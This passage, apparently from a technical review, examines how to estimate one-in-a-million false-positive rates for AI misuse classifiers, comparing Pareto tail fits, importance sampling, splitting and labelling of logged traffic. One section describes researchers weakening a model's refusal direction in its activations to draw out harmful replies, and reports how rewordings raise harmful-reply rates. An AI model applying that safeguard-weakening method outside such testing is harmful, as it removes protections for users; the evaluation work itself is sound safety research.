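Fixing the shape parameter at its limiting value of zero for Gaussian scores keeps the false-positive rate below the target but reduces detection. It puts the one-in-a-million threshold at 5.45 standard deviations instead of 4.75, and the true false-positive rate at 5.45 is only 0.03 in a million. If the harmful scores have the same spread as the benign scores and d′ is 5, detection falls from 60% to 33%.

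The next table shows how well a Pareto fit to the top 1% of scores works for four distributions from earlier sections when sampling error is negligible. The last two columns give the true false-positive rate, per million, at the threshold each method sets for a target of one in a million.

| Distribution of benign scores | Fitted ξ | Threshold from a Gaussian fit | Threshold from a Pareto fit |
|---|---|---|---|
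| Gaussian | −0.09 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Logistic | 0.00 | 180 | 1.05 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.04 | 170 | 1.6 |
| Gaussian plus 0.1% of exchanges 3 SD higher | 0.04 | 39 | 0.3 |

The Pareto fit is never off by more than a factor of four, while the Gaussian fit is off by a factor of up to 180. The Pareto fit stays within that limit even with a small group of benign users who resemble misusers, because they supply about 7% of the scores above the cut-off. With 100,000 scores, though, sampling error would usually be at least as large as the Pareto fit's errors.

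### Choosing the cut-off

A lower cut-off leaves more scores to fit but includes some that don't yet follow the limiting shape. With 100,000 scores and an exponential tail, lowering the cut-off from the top 1% to the top 5% reduces one standard error from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2. But for Gaussian scores, the index at the new cut-off is −0.20 instead of −0.13, which is further from its values near the threshold. Raising the cut-off to the top 0.1% leaves only 100 scores, and one standard error becomes a factor of 6.

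Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for making this choice. Many rely on threshold stability, which means that if the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so do the excesses over any higher cut-off v, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). An analyst can therefore repeat the fit at a series of cut-offs, plot the estimates of ξ, and look for a range where they stay constant. Belzile and Davison caution that these plots are hard to read, since neighbouring estimates share most of their data, and that a stable ξ does not prove that the curve fits. According to *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020), the value the estimate converges to changes as the cut-off rises, which is another reason for caution.

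The procedures can disagree widely. Belzile and Davison applied them to 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padua. Several chose the lowest available cut-off, 13.6 mm, while another chose 47.6 mm, which left only 54 days. The maximum likelihood estimates of the shape parameter varied with the cut-off, but the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant. This is encouraging, but the record covers 139 summers, so estimating a 100-year event requires almost no extrapolation. A developer estimating a one-in-a-million rate from 100,000 scores has to extrapolate by a factor of ten.

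### A test on toxicity scores

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied the method to a text classifier to test whether the tail index could reveal differences between language models that averages miss. Four open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, completed the same 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence beginnings. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, then gave each completion a probability of being toxic.

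Zhou first fitted the top 5% of these probabilities and estimated a tail index ξ between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. But a score that can't exceed 1 can't have a positive tail index in the limit. An index of 0.91 would put the one-in-a-million threshold about 20,000σ above the cut-off, far above 1, so the system would never flag anything. A goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the data are consistent with the fitted curve, rejected the Pareto curve for three of the four models. For Mistral-Nemo, moving the cut-off to the 99th percentile changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of the highest scores were crowded just below 1.

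Converting the probabilities to log-odds removed the apparent heavy tails:

| Model | ξ on probabilities, top 5% | ξ on log-odds, top 1% | 95% interval on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 | −0.23 to 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.09 |

All four fits now passed the goodness-of-fit test, and Zhou concluded that the true tails are light, with ξ near zero. All four intervals also include −0.09, the typical value for exactly Gaussian scores, though Mistral-Nemo's barely does. So we can't tell from these data whether the tails are exponential or Gaussian.

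The intervals are also much too wide for setting a threshold. With σ held fixed, the one-in-a-million threshold ranges from 5.3σ to 16σ above the cut-off across Qwen's interval. Even a sample of 30,000 scores has only 300 in the top 1%.

A pilot study shows how misleading a smaller sample can be. Zhou added random noise to the internal representation of Qwen's input and compared the tail of its toxicity scores with and without the noise. With 2,000 prompts, ξ rose by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was only 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the cut-off, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, and chance alone could often produce a difference as large as 0.28. The goodness-of-fit test did not reject any of the pilot's fits, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. Such a test can show that a Pareto curve describes the tail poorly, but passing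 it doesn't mean that the estimate of ξ is accurate.

When Zhou compared the models on log-odds at five cut-offs, one cut-off produced another false result. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to have different tails, because their estimates differed by 0.14 and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. No pair of models passed the same checks at the other four cut-offs. Zhou rejected the result because Qwen's estimate changed too much between neighbouring cut-offs. A developer who tries several cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the most convenient threshold would make the mistake of trusting a result that depends on the choice of cut-off.

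To avoid these errors, Zhou recommends fixing the sample size, the scale and the rule for choosing the cut-off before looking at the results. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models with 80% power requires at least 1,570 scores above the cut-off from each model, and a difference of 0.05 requires 6,280. Zhou had to change the original plan, switching to log-odds and to the 99th percentile after seeing that the first fits had failed.

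These results describe model outputs that had not been verified as benign. Some completions were plainly toxic, and 14% of Mistral-Nemo's top 1% had probabilities above 0.9. A misuse classifier's scores on verified benign traffic could have a different tail. The lessons about scale and sample size should still apply, because they follow from how the estimates work.

### Thresholds beyond the highest observed score

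Medical researchers have used the method to limit false positives. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues, 2024) aimed to set cutoffs for COVID-19 antibody tests so that only 0.5% of people without antibodies would test positive. Early tests often had fewer than 200 negative samples for setting the cutoff. The paper fitted an exponential curve to the top 5% or 10% of the negative results, which amounts to fixing ξ at zero, and compared this method with Gaussian fits and simple ranking.

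They ran 10,000 simulations per setting, drawing from distributions that they had fitted to data from two real antibody tests. With 200 negative samples, the Gaussian threshold for the first test was too low by 1.70 units on average, the ranking threshold by 0.37, and the exponential threshold by 0.02. For the second test, which had a sparser upper tail, the Gaussian threshold was 5.71 units too low and the better exponential fit was still 1.35 too low. Every method set the threshold too low on average and would therefore tend to allow too many false positives. At a looser target of 5%, simple ranking worked well and there was little reason to fit a tail.

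The more accurate threshold could greatly reduce detection. On real samples for the first test, the Gaussian threshold detected 77% of people with antibodies but gave false positives for 3% of those without. The exponential fit to the top 10% lowered false positives to about 1% but cut detection to 27%. The study's target false-positive rate of 0.5% is 5,000 times one in a million. At 0.5%, a sample of 200 would contain one false positive on average, so the study tested extrapolation only near the edge of the data.

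Gruffaz and colleagues go further, to error rates well below one divided by the number of examples. They limit false negatives, such as missed cancers, but the same mathematics applies to false positives. In both cases, the developer has a sample from the class that must not be misclassified and needs a threshold beyond its most extreme score. They switch between the upper and lower ends of a distribution by reversing the sign of every score. For a misuse classifier, the protected class is benign exchanges, and the threshold must be above their highest score.

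In that form, the method starts at the highest of N benign scores and adds a margin. It first tests whether the highest harmful score is significantly above the highest benign one. If it isn't, no useful threshold exists and the system flags nothing. Otherwise, the method takes roughly the top √N benign scores and tests whether ξ is zero or negative. If the test finds a negative ξ, the method estimates the upper limit of the benign scores and puts the threshold there. If not, the margin is:

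margin = −β ln(1 − q)

Here β is the average excess over the cut-off, and q is a confidence level that the developer chooses. With q = 0.95, the margin is 3β. Gruffaz and colleagues aim for an error rate of about 1/(N ln N), where N is the number of benign scores, so a target of one in a million requires about 88,000 scores. They describe such targets as a guide for designing the method, not a guaranteed rate.

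The method assumes that ξ isn't positive. With a heavy tail, the margin would have to be so large that the classifier would be of little use. The supporting theorem also assumes that the tail approaches its Pareto shape quickly, and Gruffaz and colleagues call their analysis an optimistic scenario. They name the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is Gaussian, as an exception. Its ξ is zero in the limit, but if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, ξ is 0.25 at the 99th percentile and still 0.16 at the one-in-a-million point. If an exponential fit to the top 1% of such scores were used to set a threshold for a one-in-a-million rate, the true rate would be about 28 in a million. A Gaussian fitted to the logarithms would be the correct model for these scores.

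Gruffaz and colleagues tested several variants of the extreme value method on four data sets: credit card fraud, corruption among Brazilian public employees, and two medical screening sets. The table shows the average numbers of missed positives and correctly cleared negatives per test fold, with each fold holding a fifth of the data. For each data set, it includes only the variant with the highest ratio of cleared negatives to misses.

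| Data set | Extreme value margin | Umbrella algorithm with logistic regression | Most extreme score, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 0.2 missed, 4,919 cleared | 0.7 missed, 12,196 cleared | 6.7 missed, 43,402 cleared |
| Corruption | 0.1 missed, 957 cleared | 0.5 missed, 783 cleared | 1.6 missed, 1,744 cleared |
| ScreenX (cancer) | 0.3 missed, 7.4 cleared | 0.7 missed, 6.2 cleared | 1.6 missed, 12.6 cleared |
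| ScreenCervical | 0.3 missed, 10.3 cleared | 0.4 missed, 12.4 cleared | 0.2 missed, 12.6 cleared |

The margin reduced misses on three of the four data sets, but on ScreenCervical the rule without a margin missed fewer positives and cleared more negatives. Because no variant was best on every data set, choosing the best one after seeing the results overstates the method's performance. On the corruption data, the rule with the margin cleared only 1.6% of the people who could safely have been cleared. In the mirrored problem, a classifier with the same trade-off would detect 1.6% of harmful exchanges.

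These tests can't confirm how accurate the method would be at error rates as low as one in a million. Each corruption fold had about 86 positives, so an average of 0.1 misses corresponds to an error rate of around one in 1,000. The results show that a margin helps in that range.

Starting from the highest score also makes the method sensitive to labelling errors, as Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 unreviewed exchanges has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A single harmful exchange could have the highest "benign" score and push the threshold far too high. Gruffaz and colleagues tried starting from a lower rank, but this increased misses when the labels were clean. Developers using the method should at least have someone read the top few dozen exchanges before fitting.

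### Missing groups and changed traffic

The theorem describes how one distribution behaves far out in its tail, so it can't supply information about people missing from the sample. Suppose one benign exchange in 100,000 comes from a specialist whose requests score like real misuse, with a mean five standard deviations above that of other benign traffic. This group alone adds about six false positives per million exchanges at a threshold near 4.75. A random sample of 100,000 benign exchanges has a 37% chance of containing no exchanges from the group and a 37% chance of containing only one. The Pareto fit would look the same with or without the group. A sample of 3 million would contain about 30 such exchanges, but with that much data the developer could also count false positives directly.

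A tail that mixes several kinds of text may not follow any single Pareto curve at a usable cut-off. Zhou also scored the completions by how low a probability another language model assigned them. This score has no upper limit, so crowding near 1 was not an issue, yet the goodness-of-fit test rejected the Pareto curve for every model at all three cut-offs. The highest scores came from computer code, website boilerplate and stray end markers rather than ordinary prose. Changing the scale can't fix such a mixture, but a developer who finds one at the top of the benign scores could fit each kind of text separately, if there is enough of each.

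The theory also doesn't account for changes in traffic. Engelke and colleagues say their framework assumes new data come from the same distribution as the sample, even when the new values are extreme. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls a threshold from a Pareto fit "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". The things it says developers must check include a shift between calibration and deployment, dependence between observations, and the fit of the model.

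How much a change in the scores raises the false-positive rate depends on the shape of the tail. If the tail is exponential and every score rises by the same amount, the rate grows by the same factor at every threshold above the cut-off. A shift that triples a 1% rate would then also triple a one-in-a-million rate, whereas with Gaussian scores it would multiply the one-in-a-million rate by eight. If the exponential tail's scale σ grows by 24% instead, the one-in-a-million rate rises about sixfold, even when the share of scores above the cut-off stays the same.

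Extreme value theory can help detect such changes. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues used it in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) to make image classifiers abstain on inputs unlike their training data. They measured how far each input lay from known examples in the classifier's internal representation and fitted the tail of those distances. A developer could use a similar check to notice unfamiliar traffic, but would still have to score and label new benign exchanges to learn how many the system now flags.

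## Sampling rare false positives, and tests against known rates

An extreme value fit depends on whichever high scores turn up in a random sample. A developer can instead look for false positives by running the classifier on benign exchanges it is likely to flag, then correcting for oversampling them. This replaces extrapolation with measurement, but the correction requires knowing how common each kind of exchange is in real traffic.

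### Importance sampling

Suppose one benign exchange in 10,000 comes from a virologist, and the classifier flags 1% of virologists' exchanges and nothing else. The false-positive rate is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. A random sample of 2,000 exchanges would probably contain none from virologists. The developer therefore tests 1,000 exchanges from virologists and 1,000 from everyone else, and the classifier flags ten, all from virologists. Virologists supply half of this sample but only one in 10,000 real exchanges, so each flag gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Adding up the weights and dividing by the sample size gives 10 × 0.0002/2,000, or one in a million, which matches the false-positive rate.

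Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of exchange x in real benign traffic and q(x) its probability in the distribution that the developer samples from. With n draws from q, the estimate is:

F ≈ (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the draws that the classifier flags

The estimate equals the true rate on average, provided that q gives every exchange that could be flagged some chance of being drawn. The choice of q determines how much individual estimates vary. If benign scores follow a standard Gaussian and the developer draws from a Gaussian centred on the threshold at 4.753, about half of the draws exceed the threshold. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 7% of the rate. Reaching the same precision by counting false positives in ordinary traffic would take roughly 185 million exchanges.

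A poor choice of q can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the classifier also flags one in a million exchanges from people who aren't virologists, so that the true rate is two in a million. In 999 samples out of 1,000, the developer sees none of these flags and still gets an estimate of about one in a million. In the remaining sample, one of these flags appears with a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 1,000 in a million. Almost every estimate is therefore about half the true rate, even though the average over many samples is correct.

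The virologist example works because the developer knows each group's share of traffic and samples at random within the group. If the developer instead chooses individual exchanges or writes new ones, the estimate requires p(x) itself, and nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will send a particular message. A developer could train a language model to imitate users and use its probabilities as p, but this would give the false-positive rate on simulated traffic. The model would also be least reliable for unusual requests, which cause most false positives.

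### Multilevel splitting

Another method reaches the rare region in stages. Choose a series of rising score levels L₁, L₂ and so on, ending at the threshold t. The chance of reaching t is the chance of reaching the first level, multiplied by the chance of reaching each later level from the one before:

P(score ≥ t) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ t | score ≥ Lₖ)

Six stages that each pass a tenth of the cases together pass one in a million. The developer starts with, say, 1,000 benign exchanges and sets the first level so that 100 of them score above it. The developer then discards the other 900 and replaces them with copies of the 100. A random procedure changes each copy slightly and rejects any change that takes its score back below the level. After enough changes, the copies are nearly independent examples of benign exchanges above that level, and the developer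 repeats the process with the next level. In the ideal case, the standard error after six stages is 23% of the rate. Matching that by counting would take about 18 million exchanges.

Splitting doesn't need a good q chosen in advance, but it still needs p. The random changes must produce each kind of exchange as often as it occurs in real traffic, so the procedure has to compare the probabilities of the old and new versions. With harmful-content classifiers, editing a question until its score rises can also easily make it harmful, for example by turning a question about vaccines into one about weapons. Someone would have to check that the high-scoring versions were still benign, or the method would count correct flags as false positives.

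### Labelling logged exchanges by score

A developer with traffic logs doesn't need to write down p, because the logs are already a sample from it, but labelling is still the bottleneck. Since the classifier has scored every logged exchange, the developer can sort the log into bands by score, label many exchanges near the threshold and few elsewhere, and weight each label by the number of exchanges it represents.

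The table shows a plan for a log of 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. The counts assume Gaussian scores with d′ = 5, but the method doesn't require this.

| Score, in standard deviations above the benign mean | Exchanges in the log | Exchanges labelled | Exchanges each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.753 | 700 | 350 | 2 |
| 4.5 to 4.753 | 330 | 165 | 2 |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | 3,000 | 300 | 10 |
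| Below 4.0 | about 100 million | 1,000 | about 100,000 |

If reviewers find 50 benign exchanges among the 350 sampled from the top band, the log contains about 100 false positives, and the rate is about one in a million. The top band is enough to estimate the rate at a fixed threshold, and the next two bands are needed only to estimate it at lower thresholds. About 120 of the 165 labels in the second band would be benign, so lowering the threshold to 4.5 would raise the rate to 3.4 in a million. Labelling 1,815 exchanges chosen at random from the whole log would almost certainly miss the exchanges above the threshold, since there is only about a 1% chance that even one of them would score above 4.753.

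The bottom band contains about 160 harmful exchanges, but the 1,000 exchanges sampled from it for labelling would almost certainly include none of them. If a reviewer mislabelled one benign exchange in that sample as harmful, the weighted estimate would rise by 100,000 harmful exchanges, 100 times the true total. The plan therefore measures false positives well but can't measure how much low-scoring misuse the classifier misses.

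Sampling also reduces the number of labels needed, but not the amount of traffic. Labelling half of the top band adds an error of about 9% to the estimated rate. The number of false positives in the log varies by chance by another 10%, which more labelling can't reduce. A log of a million exchanges would contain about one false positive, however carefully the developer chose what to label.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) gives a small example of sampling by score. A central bank used a language model to classify text from its meetings with businesses. Labelling 60 items from each of ten score bands, instead of a random sample, cut the spread of the estimated detection rate from 0.034 to 0.014.

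Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two ideas. Their method first divides the log into groups and gives each group a share of the labels in proportion to its size. Within a group, it selects items with a probability that depends on the classifier's score, then reweights them. Let wⱼ be group j's share of the log, nⱼ its number of labels, N the total number of logged items and Nⱼ the number in the group. If the method picks item i with probability qᵢ on each draw, the estimated error rate is:

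Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) Σ (1/Nⱼ)/qᵢ, where the inner sum covers the labelled errors in group j

They tested it on six data sets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the mean squared error with 100 labels was about one-ninth of that with random sampling. The gains were usually smaller. On a breast cancer data set with 50 labels, the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, while score-based selection alone was slightly worse than random. On another set of digits with 80 labels, score-based selection alone was 3.44 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combined method was 2.20 times as efficient.

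Giving each group labels in proportion to its size would fail if the groups were the score bands in the table. The top band holds seven exchanges in a million, so it would receive no labels under any realistic budget. A developer would have to group by something else, such as language or product, and use the score-based selection to find the exchanges near the threshold. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested error rates only down to 0.44%, or 4,400 in a million, so the size of the gain at much lower rates is unknown.

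### A Gaussian tail tested against four billion runs

None of these methods shows whether a Gaussian extrapolation would have given the right answer, because checking that requires counting how often the rare event happens. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, could count it because they used language models small enough to run billions of times. They measured how often a model output a particular token as its next word when given random input.

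Wu and Hilton used three transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. The random inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, and English and Spanish words. Each token was drawn independently, so the probability of any input was known exactly. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution, then selected up to 256 target tokens that the model had output at rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, in which plain sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

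A model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit and chooses the token with the highest logit. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, so it is on the same kind of scale as a classifier's log-odds. The target token corresponds to a false positive, and the gap between its logit and the highest one corresponds to the score.

Gaussian Logit Difference is the closest of the four methods to the calculation in signal detection theory. It measures the gap on random inputs, fits a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reads off how much of the tail reaches zero, where the target token wins. In practice Wu and Hilton replaced the tail integral with a formula of similar shape:

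estimate = exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c

With a = 1/√2 and ε = 0, the exponential is proportional to the height of the fitted curve at zero.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition takes the activation vectors from just before the model computes its logits and splits each into a component along one important direction and a remainder. It pairs every component with every remainder, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token.

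The other two methods are forms of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling favours tokens at each position of the input according to how strongly they raise the target's logit. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high target logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

To score an estimate e of a true rate r, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

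loss = r/e − ln(r/e) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives each method's average loss over the eight distributions. The last column gives the typical factor by which the estimates were wrong, calculated from the study's second measure, the squared error of the logarithm. The constant is the best single guess for all the tokens in a distribution.

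| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 13 to 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 11 to 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 7 to 9 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 4 to 7 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 to 6 |

The Gaussian estimate was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token, and it was slightly worse in two of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution.

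Even this result overstates the accuracy of the plain tail integral. Wu and Hilton chose the values of a, b, c and ε to minimize the loss against the known rates, leaving out one token at a time and testing on that token. If the plain tail integral had been 100 times too low for every token, this tuning would have corrected it. A developer with a new classifier has no known rates to tune against. The other three methods were tuned similarly, so the ranking is reasonably fair, but all the losses are lower than they would have been without tuning.

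The study doesn't establish why the Gaussian did so badly. One likely cause is that a token may have the highest logit only on a few unusual inputs, like the few high-scoring benign users in earlier examples. The gap also depends on the highest of about 48,000 logits, and a maximum tends not to be Gaussian. Both features are weaker in a misuse classifier's log-odds, unless the classifier scores an exchange by its highest-scoring token. The result is strong evidence that a Gaussian fit to a neural network's outputs can fail at these rates, but it doesn't show how large an error to expect for a classifier.

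Importance sampling did better because it found real inputs that produced the target, but it fails when such inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would never find such an input and would return zero, although the probability is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

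### The same test without the tuning

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that both importance sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero. The earlier study's adjustment avoided this by adding a small constant to every estimate, but choosing that constant required knowing the true rates.

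Parulekar and Liu point out that the true rates are uncertain at the low end. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of 48%. They also fixed an error in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results.

Their replacement loss stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment of the estimates. For a true rate r and an estimate e it is:

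loss = r^(α−2) × ∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much more an underestimate is penalized than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, the two are penalized about equally. A tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3, and a hundredfold error gives about 16. An estimate of zero for a token with a true rate of one in ten million gives a loss of more than 300. At α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

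They also introduced a new estimator, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations instead of its text. Activations are continuous, so small changes are easy to define, whereas changing a single word can alter a text completely. The estimator records the activations for 65,536 random inputs, rescales them, and fits a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom to each coordinate. It then starts with 2,000 activation vectors and at each level keeps the 40% with the smallest gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit. Copies of these replace the rest, and 900 small random moves spread the copies out. Reaching a rate of one in a million takes about 15 levels.

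The table gives the average losses at α = 1.5, where over- and underestimates count about equally.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 456 | 453 | 380 |

The two importance sampling methods, which did best in the earlier study, came last by a wide margin. Much of their apparent accuracy had depended on an adjustment that used the true rates. Splitting did best on two of the models and roughly tied on the third, but it no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition consistently when Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least certain true rates. At α = 2, where underestimates are penalized far more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best on all three models because it tends to overestimate.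 Someone setting a threshold could reasonably prefer either kind of error, depending on whether missed misuse or false flags matter more.

The study didn't score Gaussian Logit Difference, but Parulekar and Liu tested a Gaussian fit in a side experiment. They varied the distribution they fitted to the activations, using 12 target tokens for each of three input distributions. On hexadecimal strings, the hardest case, a Gaussian gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of the tokens. With Student's t distributions, the share was 50% at ten degrees of freedom, 8% at five and zero at three. On the other two input distributions, the choice made little difference. These estimates weren't tuned against the true rates, so the errors show how badly an uncorrected Gaussian assumption can underestimate them, although the experiment covered few tokens and only one model.

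A developer could try the same approach on a probe, since a probe's input is a set of activations. The developer would not need a formula for user traffic, but would have to assume a shape for the tails of the activation distribution. The experiment with hexadecimal strings shows how much that assumption can matter. The sampler may also reach activations that no real text would produce.

### Rare replies to a fixed request

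Importance sampling is more reliable when the randomness comes from the model rather than its users. A language model chooses each token of a reply at random from known probabilities, so anyone with access to them can calculate p for the whole reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling in this way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request.

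First, five models each received the same 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by weakening a direction in its activations associated with refusing, which makes harmful replies more common. They could also blend the unsafe model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Both options keep the ratio p/q from becoming extreme. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests. The unsafe model then wrote the replies, a judge model marked the harmful ones, and the researchers weighted each harmful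 reply by p/q.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples, while 500 ordinary replies would usually include no harmful ones. But 10,000 ordinary replies contain only about one harmful reply at that rate, so the comparison is weak where the method is most useful. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful reply. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and no count supports them. Angell and colleagues also note that the method needs the model's weights and that the judge makes mistakes.

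Small changes in a request's wording had large effects on the rate. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in ten million. Among 25 rewordings with nearly the same meaning, the highest rate was 28%. An average over many requests can therefore depend mostly on a few phrasings that a small test set doesn't contain.

A classifier may flag some benign requests only when the model happens to answer in unusual detail. For any given request, a developer could use importance sampling to estimate how often that happens. Estimating the overall false-positive rate would still require a representative sample of what users ask.

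### Extrapolated and counted rates in other fields

All three studies measure rare outputs of language models, not the false positives of a deployed classifier, whose benign inputs come from people rather than a formula. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare extrapolated and counted false-positive rates below 0.01% for a harmful-content classifier. Apart from the work on watermarks, the nearest comparisons come from image search, hardware testing and surveillance.

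*Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) uses a test on 5 million irrelevant images to predict how well an image search would work among 100 million. For each query, the prediction requires the share of irrelevant images that score higher than the correct one, which is much like a false-positive rate with the threshold at the correct image's score. When fewer than five sampled images scored higher, Meivar and Avidan fitted a generalized Pareto curve to roughly the top 200 scores. They didn't allow a positive tail index because their similarity scores can't exceed 1.

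Meivar and Avidan then checked the forecasts against the full 100 million images. For five models on the main benchmark, the average error in the accuracy score was 0.005, on true scores between 0.15 and 0.27. Plain counts from the sample overestimated accuracy by 0.057 on average, because a count of zero implies that a rare competitor never occurs. The forecasts' accuracy is encouraging at rates far below one in a million, but the extrapolation covered only a factor of 20. The accuracy score also averages over more than 1,000 queries, so errors in individual tails can cancel. They stress that the sample must be random, since the first 5 million files in a collection may resemble one another.

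A detector of hardware faults is a less reassuring case. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, studied a check that computes the same sums in two ways during a matrix multiplication and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. Rounding causes small differences even on healthy hardware. Khosla fitted a generalized Pareto curve to the largest 1% of about 80 million such differences and used it to set a threshold for one false alarm in a million multiplications.

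No count confirmed that rate, and an earlier pilot run is evidence against it. The pilot's 2,000 multiplications, run without injected faults, included a difference of 3.25 millionths, above the threshold of 3.14 millionths. If the false-alarm rate were one in a million, a run of that length would have only a 0.2% chance of containing a difference above the threshold. Fitting the top 0.1% instead of the top 1% raised the threshold by 6%, to just above the pilot's maximum. Khosla had decided in advance to trust the extrapolation if the thresholds from different cut-offs agreed within a factor of two, and these two easily did. In a tail this steep, a difference of a few percent in the threshold can change the false-alarm rate many times over, so the developer should compare the rates as well.

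Pollanen compared a surveillance model's predictions with counts from 30,162 census records. The model treated matches to a suspicious profile as independent. It predicted a false-alert rate of 3.7% at one threshold, where the count gave 5.9%, and 0.4% at the strictest threshold, where the count gave 0.3%. The first prediction was too low and the second too high, so adjusting the second by extending the trend in errors from looser thresholds would have made it worse.

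A large AI provider could run the missing test on its own logs. Suppose it has 100 million exchanges from a silent trial and has confirmed about 100 false positives above some threshold, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 20%. It could repeatedly draw 10,000 or 100,000 benign exchanges from the same log, fit a Gaussian and a Pareto tail to each draw, and compare the predicted rates at that threshold with the measured rate. Repeating the comparison with exchanges from a later month would show how much of the error comes from the fitted curve and how much from changes in traffic.
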